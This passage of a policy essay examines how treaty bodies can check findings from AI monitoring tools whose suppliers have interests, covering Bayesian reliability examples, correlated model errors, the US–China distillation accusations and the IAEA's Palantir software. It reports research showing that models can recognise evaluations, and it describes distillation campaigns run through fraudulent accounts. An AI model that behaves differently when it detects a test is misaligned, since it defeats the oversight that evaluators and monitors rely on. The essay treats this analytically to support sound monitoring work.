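
All of these tests assume that a tool behaves the same way in a test as in real work, but models can often tell the two apart. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its behaviour and often understood their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector that read this activity would pick out the test more than 70% of the time.

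A model can recognise a test without acting on it. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others, though he does not rule out an effect. He also cites work in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. But in one case he mentions, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

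Seeded cases help because they arrive among real files in the same format. The body can check how convincing they are with a method like that of *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which asks models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. If the tool can pick out the seeded files more often than chance, the testers need more convincing ones. They should also compare the tool's results on seeded files with those on real cases that inspectors later resolved. If the tool does much better on the seeded files, it may have recognised them, or they may be too easy.

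A pass can't rule out every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A monitoring body should describe a pass just as narrowly, naming the version and settings tested, the parties compared and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

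## Checking findings that rest on an interested firm

A tool that has passed every test can still be wrong about a particular site, and its supplier may profit from the error. A monitoring body therefore has to recheck each case before it turns an alert into a finding. The accused state will look for anything in the finding that came from the supplier, so the body should look for it first.

### From an alert to a finding

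The check has five steps:

1. Record the origin of every item of evidence: who collected it, who has handled it since and which tool has read it.
2. Exclude the supplier from the judgment. Its engineers may explain in writing how the tool works, but they do not see the draft finding or comment on the case.
3. Look for evidence that the supplier has not touched.
4. Get a second reading of the same material from a tool or team with no stake in the result.
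5. Write down how much of the case would remain without the supplier's contribution.

In the opening case, a rival's model flagged a data centre for breaking a cap on training compute. An origin record for that case might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Who produced it | What the supplier did with it | What remains without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A satellite company | Its model counted the cooling units | The images, which analysts can count again |
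| Export records for 60,000 chips | A customs agency | Its platform linked the buyer to this site | The records, but not the link |
| Electricity figures | The grid operator | Nothing | Everything |
| Estimate of the training run's size | The supplier's model | Produced it | Nothing |
| Advice that the power pattern shows training | The supplier's engineer | Gave it | Nothing |

The electricity figures are the safest evidence, because the grid operator collected them for billing and the supplier never handled them. The customs records are genuine, but they count against this site only if the buyer delivers there, and so far the only evidence of that comes from the supplier's platform. An analyst may be able to confirm the link from a company registry or a delivery note, but until then the body doesn't know where the 60,000 chips are.

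Seemingly independent evidence can come from an interested firm. Planet has said it would use Anthropic's Claude to analyse its satellite imagery, so a Planet report on a site might include Claude's interpretation as well as Planet's images. A supplier could also tell a journalist about its own alert, and the body might then collect the article as a separate source. Analysts should trace each item to whoever first observed the fact and count reports with the same origin as one.

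The students in Cain's experiments moved towards a suggested answer even after a warning that it came from someone with a conflict of interest. At least one analyst should therefore read the original documents before seeing the tool's summary.

The 500-site example illustrates the last step. Ten sites are in violation and 490 are not, so the initial odds against a violation at any one site are 49 to 1. The unbiased tool flags 90% of violations and 2% of compliant sites, which makes an alert 45 times as likely at a violating site. After an alert, the odds of a violation are 45 to 49, a probability of about 48%, as before. Suppose the body also obtains a power reading that is 10 times as likely at a violating site. If the reading and the alert are independent, the probability of a violation rises to 90%. Without the alert, it is 17%, so the case against the site depends on the supplier.

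An inspector's chip count might be much stronger evidence. If the count is 200 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one, the probability of a violation is 80% without the alert and above 99% with it. The body could defend that finding even if the accused state persuaded everyone to ignore the tool. Real evidence seldom comes with such exact figures, but analysts can estimate both probabilities and write them down before they know how the accused state will respond.

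A treaty body could base its published finding only on the evidence that passes this step, and mention the alert as the reason it investigated. But this would not make the choice of site fair. If the tool flags its supplier's rivals more readily than its supplier's friends, every finding against a rival may be correct while similar violations elsewhere go unnoticed, just as cybersecurity firms' accurate reports left out victims who could not pay. Random inspections of sites the tool did not flag are the best protection against this bias.

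### What a second reading adds

Suppose the monitoring body in the 500-site example buys a second tool with the same error rates as the first, and acts only when both tools flag a site. Each tool catches 90% of violations. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81% of violations, or 8.1 of the 10, and 0.04% of compliant sites, or about one false alert every five years.

A second tool helps less if it shares some of the first tool's weaknesses. The first tool raises 9.8 false alerts a year. If the second repeats 30% of them, about 2.9 remain, and the share of alerts that are correct drops from 98% to 73%.

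| Rule | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 9 | 1 | 9.8 | 48% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Both must flag, 30% of false alarms repeated | 8.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 73% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9.9 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 34% |

Requiring both tools to flag a violation nearly doubles the number missed, from 1 in 10 to 1.9 in 10. It also gives each supplier a veto over findings, which would suit a supplier that wanted to protect itself. The biased tool in the earlier example caught only 60% of violations on its supplier's side. If it were paired with an unbiased tool under this rule, the two together would catch only 54%, so the body would miss 4.6 violations in 10 instead of 4.

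It is better to let either tool open a case and have people examine the disagreements. With 30% of false alarms repeated, the two tools would disagree about 16 sites a year, and roughly 2 of those would be real violations. A small team can review 16 cases a year, and discarding them would mean missing the 2 violations.

The body can estimate the overlap from its seeded cases, but only roughly. Among 590 compliant files, the first tool would raise about 12 false alarms. If the second tool repeated 4 of them, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. At those two extremes, about 89% and 56% of joint alerts would be correct. Pooling results from several rounds of testing narrows the range.

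Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

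*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A monitoring body that picks the two strongest models on the market may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

The 30% in the example does not come from either study. Kim and colleagues' figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but a monitoring body needs to know how often the second tool is wrong when the first one is. Although the studies used older models and ordinary test questions rather than power records, they are a good reason to distrust the 98%.

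Checking a finding with a different method may help more than using a second language model. An engineer could calculate a site's maximum computing capacity from its electricity supply, or a simple program could compare the chip register with delivery dates. These methods also make errors, but probably not the same ones as a language model. If the body does use two models, it should check the interest register for ownership ties, since Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic. It should also ask whether one model was trained using the other, a practice companies have been arguing about since February 2026.

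### American companies accuse their Chinese rivals

Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets developers generate large volumes of training data automatically. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models, whose owners forbid it.

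The distillation dispute resembles a monitoring case because the accusers compete with the accused and hold most of the evidence, and the US government has repeated their accusations as its own assessment. Nobody is accused of breaking an international AI agreement, though, because none covers distillation.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about the Chinese company DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third parties that hid the source of the requests. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI based this on an internal review and also said that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

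Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the three had used resellers that run large networks of such accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
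|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, plus timing that matched its published product plans |

These claims are specific and could embarrass Anthropic if they were wrong. But an outsider can look up only the product plans and the public profiles, and needs Anthropic's records to compare them with anything. The post contains no logs, and the one prompt it includes only approximates the real prompts.

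Anthropic also had a policy interest in the result. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and used the post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for them. Chinese companies' fast progress had looked like evidence that the limits were failing, but Anthropic attributed much of that progress to American models. Anthropic may be right, but a monitoring body would still record this policy interest in the register next to the evidence.

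### From company claims to a government advisory

The US government took up the accusations in April. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office signed a memo saying the government had information indicating that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memo appeared a few weeks before President Trump's trip to Beijing.

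The White House promised to share information about the attacks and help companies coordinate against them. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies named in Anthropic's post, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in June of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5.

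The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and list which models each company used. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

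The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that accusing a state of knowing about an activity is a weaker charge than accusing it of directing that activity. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treats the claim of awareness as an inference.

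The agencies have an interest too. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to stop campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American developers, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026). Protecting a national lead is a normal aim for a government, but a neutral investigator would not share it.

### China's reply

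China rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for the Global Times, a state newspaper, complain that the agencies provided no evidence.

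China's Foreign Ministry also called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

China's strongest argument is that the American companies apply a double standard. CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work without permission, and Fortune (2026) reported disagreement over where ordinary industry practice ends. But the American companies also complain about false accounts and disguised traffic, and calling distillation normal does not address those complaints. The ministry also did not offer any training records that could show where the Chinese companies got their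 data.

### What the advisory says about its sources

In their pages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies cite only DeepSeek's own technical report. They cite it for the company's published training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. They do not explain in those pages how they learned which American models each company had used. That information could have come from the American companies' logs, intercepted messages or both.

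Some of the evidence clearly overlaps with what the companies had published. SecureWorld reports that the agencies point to industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The advisory also repeats the statement in Anthropic's February post that MiniMax switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies may have verified this separately, but a reader can't tell, so the advisory should not count as independent confirmation.

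Outsiders can check the dates in a finding, and some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. R1 came out in January 2025, before either model. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, and the date error does not clear DeepSeek. But someone should have checked the list against the models' release dates before publishing it, because a monitoring body could lose a good case over a mistake like this.

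The American companies are not fully independent of one another either. Anthropic says that industry partners confirmed its attributions in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has set up a system for sharing threat information. This is sensible security practice, but one company's suspicion can reach the others before they look at their own logs. Another Just Security article says the three companies' disclosures make it "now clear" that Chinese efficiency did not rest on engineering alone. Before accepting this, an inspector would want to know what each company had seen for itself.

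### Using evidence that only the companies hold

A monitoring body that refused all evidence from interested companies would have almost no case here. Only Anthropic has the full record of requests to its service, including the payment details and internet addresses behind the accounts, though cloud providers and resellers have parts of it. If a future agreement banned this kind of copying, excluding the victim's logs would let most violators escape.

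The logs can show who asked Claude for what, but no audit of them could show what the customer did with the answers. To prove that Moonshot trained a model on them, an inspector would need Moonshot's training data. The number of exchanges alone also doesn't establish how much they would help a model. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would be trivial next to the trillions of tokens in a model's main training run. But later training stages use far less data. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes one with about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 good answers could make a real difference at that stage.

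A body can treat the logs as evidence from an interested party. It could send an auditor to the accusing company to draw a random sample of accounts, rather than accept the company's selection. The auditor could include ordinary accounts to see how often the company's method wrongly labels them, and compare the sample with records held by payment firms and internet providers, which have less stake in the outcome. Some cloud providers have a stake in the accuser, so their confirmation is weaker evidence. The accused company should then have a chance to explain the accounts and show where its training data came from. A treaty could require it to do so, whereas the American companies cannot compel DeepSeek.

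Judged this way, the public evidence makes it likely that people at several Chinese companies used disguised accounts to collect American models' outputs on a large scale. Three American companies reported this in some detail, and China hardly disputed the conduct in its reply. The evidence is much weaker that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and weakest that the Chinese government knew about it. Without the American companies' logs and everything derived from them, the public evidence would be little more than motive, opportunity and a market in resold access. The agencies may have secret evidence that fills the gaps, but a treaty body could not ask China to accept it unseen.

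The advisory also creates a practical problem for monitoring bodies, because it recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web warns that innocent customers could receive worse answers without knowing. A body that tests a hosted tool sends it hundreds of similar files, which looks rather like distillation. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told of any changes, but a company can only tell the ones it recognises. The body's contract should forbid undisclosed changes to the answers it receives, and the body should repeat some test questions from an ordinary account to see whether the answers differ.

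### Palantir's software at the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have faced the claim that a supplier's software replaced their own judgment.

MOSAIC was a project to modernise the computer systems that IAEA inspectors use. According to the agency, it ran for three years, finished in 2018 and cost €41 million. Bloomberg reported that year that software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, was central to the project's data analysis and helped inspectors see links between people, places and materials. MOSAIC was the agency's name for the whole project, although critics often describe it as a Palantir product.

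Palantir's ties to the US and Israeli governments gave Iran a reason to object. The company received early investment from the CIA's venture fund, works for the US military and announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. These ties belong in an interest register, but they are not evidence that anyone altered the software's output.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Critics of the attack alleged that Palantir's software had generated the suspicions about Iran, that the agency had acted on them, and that the result had served as a pretext for war. No public document traces a conclusion about Iran to the software's output, and public accounts of the contract do not show how much weight inspectors gave that output. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the allegation or completely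 rule it out.

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered the charge in October. He rejected the idea that the agency blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of a UN meeting. In that account, he said AI helped filter and sort information, while the agency's inspectors carried out inspections and drew the conclusions.

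At a press conference on 29 October, an Iranian journalist suggested to Grossi that an IAEA report had led to a war. Grossi strongly rejected this and said the report was not fundamentally different from what the agency had been saying for years, according to UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025). That is a fair answer about the report's novelty, but it doesn't address the software, which the agency had also been using for years. Grossi was a candidate for UN secretary-general at the time and had to deny that his candidacy would lead him to please particular countries. The people who make a finding can have interests too, so a monitoring body should register their interests as well as the supplier's.

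### When it is enough that inspectors decide

Grossi's answer is convincing where the inspectors had evidence that the software could not have produced. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in them. Israel had an interest in the accusation, and the inspectors sampled the site because of its tip, but neither that interest nor Palantir's software could explain the uranium unless someone had planted it or tampered with the samples.

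The same answer is weaker for Lavisan-Shian, another site in the dispute. Iran had razed it in 2003 and 2004, and the agency saw no value in taking new samples there, so it relied more on documents and other information. Software that links documents could matter much more in such a case. To answer the critics, the agency would have to show that its analysts had read the original documents and could reach the same conclusion without the software's links.

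AI inspectors will often have weaker evidence than nuclear inspectors, who can test uranium samples. A chip count or a sealed power meter can provide comparable physical evidence, but a finished training run may leave only logs, invoices and interviews. If one supplier's tool found, translated and summarised those records, an inspector who signs the finding may add little independent checking.

A body can test whether its inspectors make their own decisions by counting how often they disagree with the tool. In the 500-site example, the unbiased tool raises about 19 alerts a year and about 10 are false, so inspectors who examine the evidence properly should reject roughly half. If they confirm 18 out of 19, either the tool is far better than its tests suggested or the inspectors are following it. Adding a few deliberately false alerts would help distinguish between these explanations, because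 inspectors who confirm those too are not checking the evidence.
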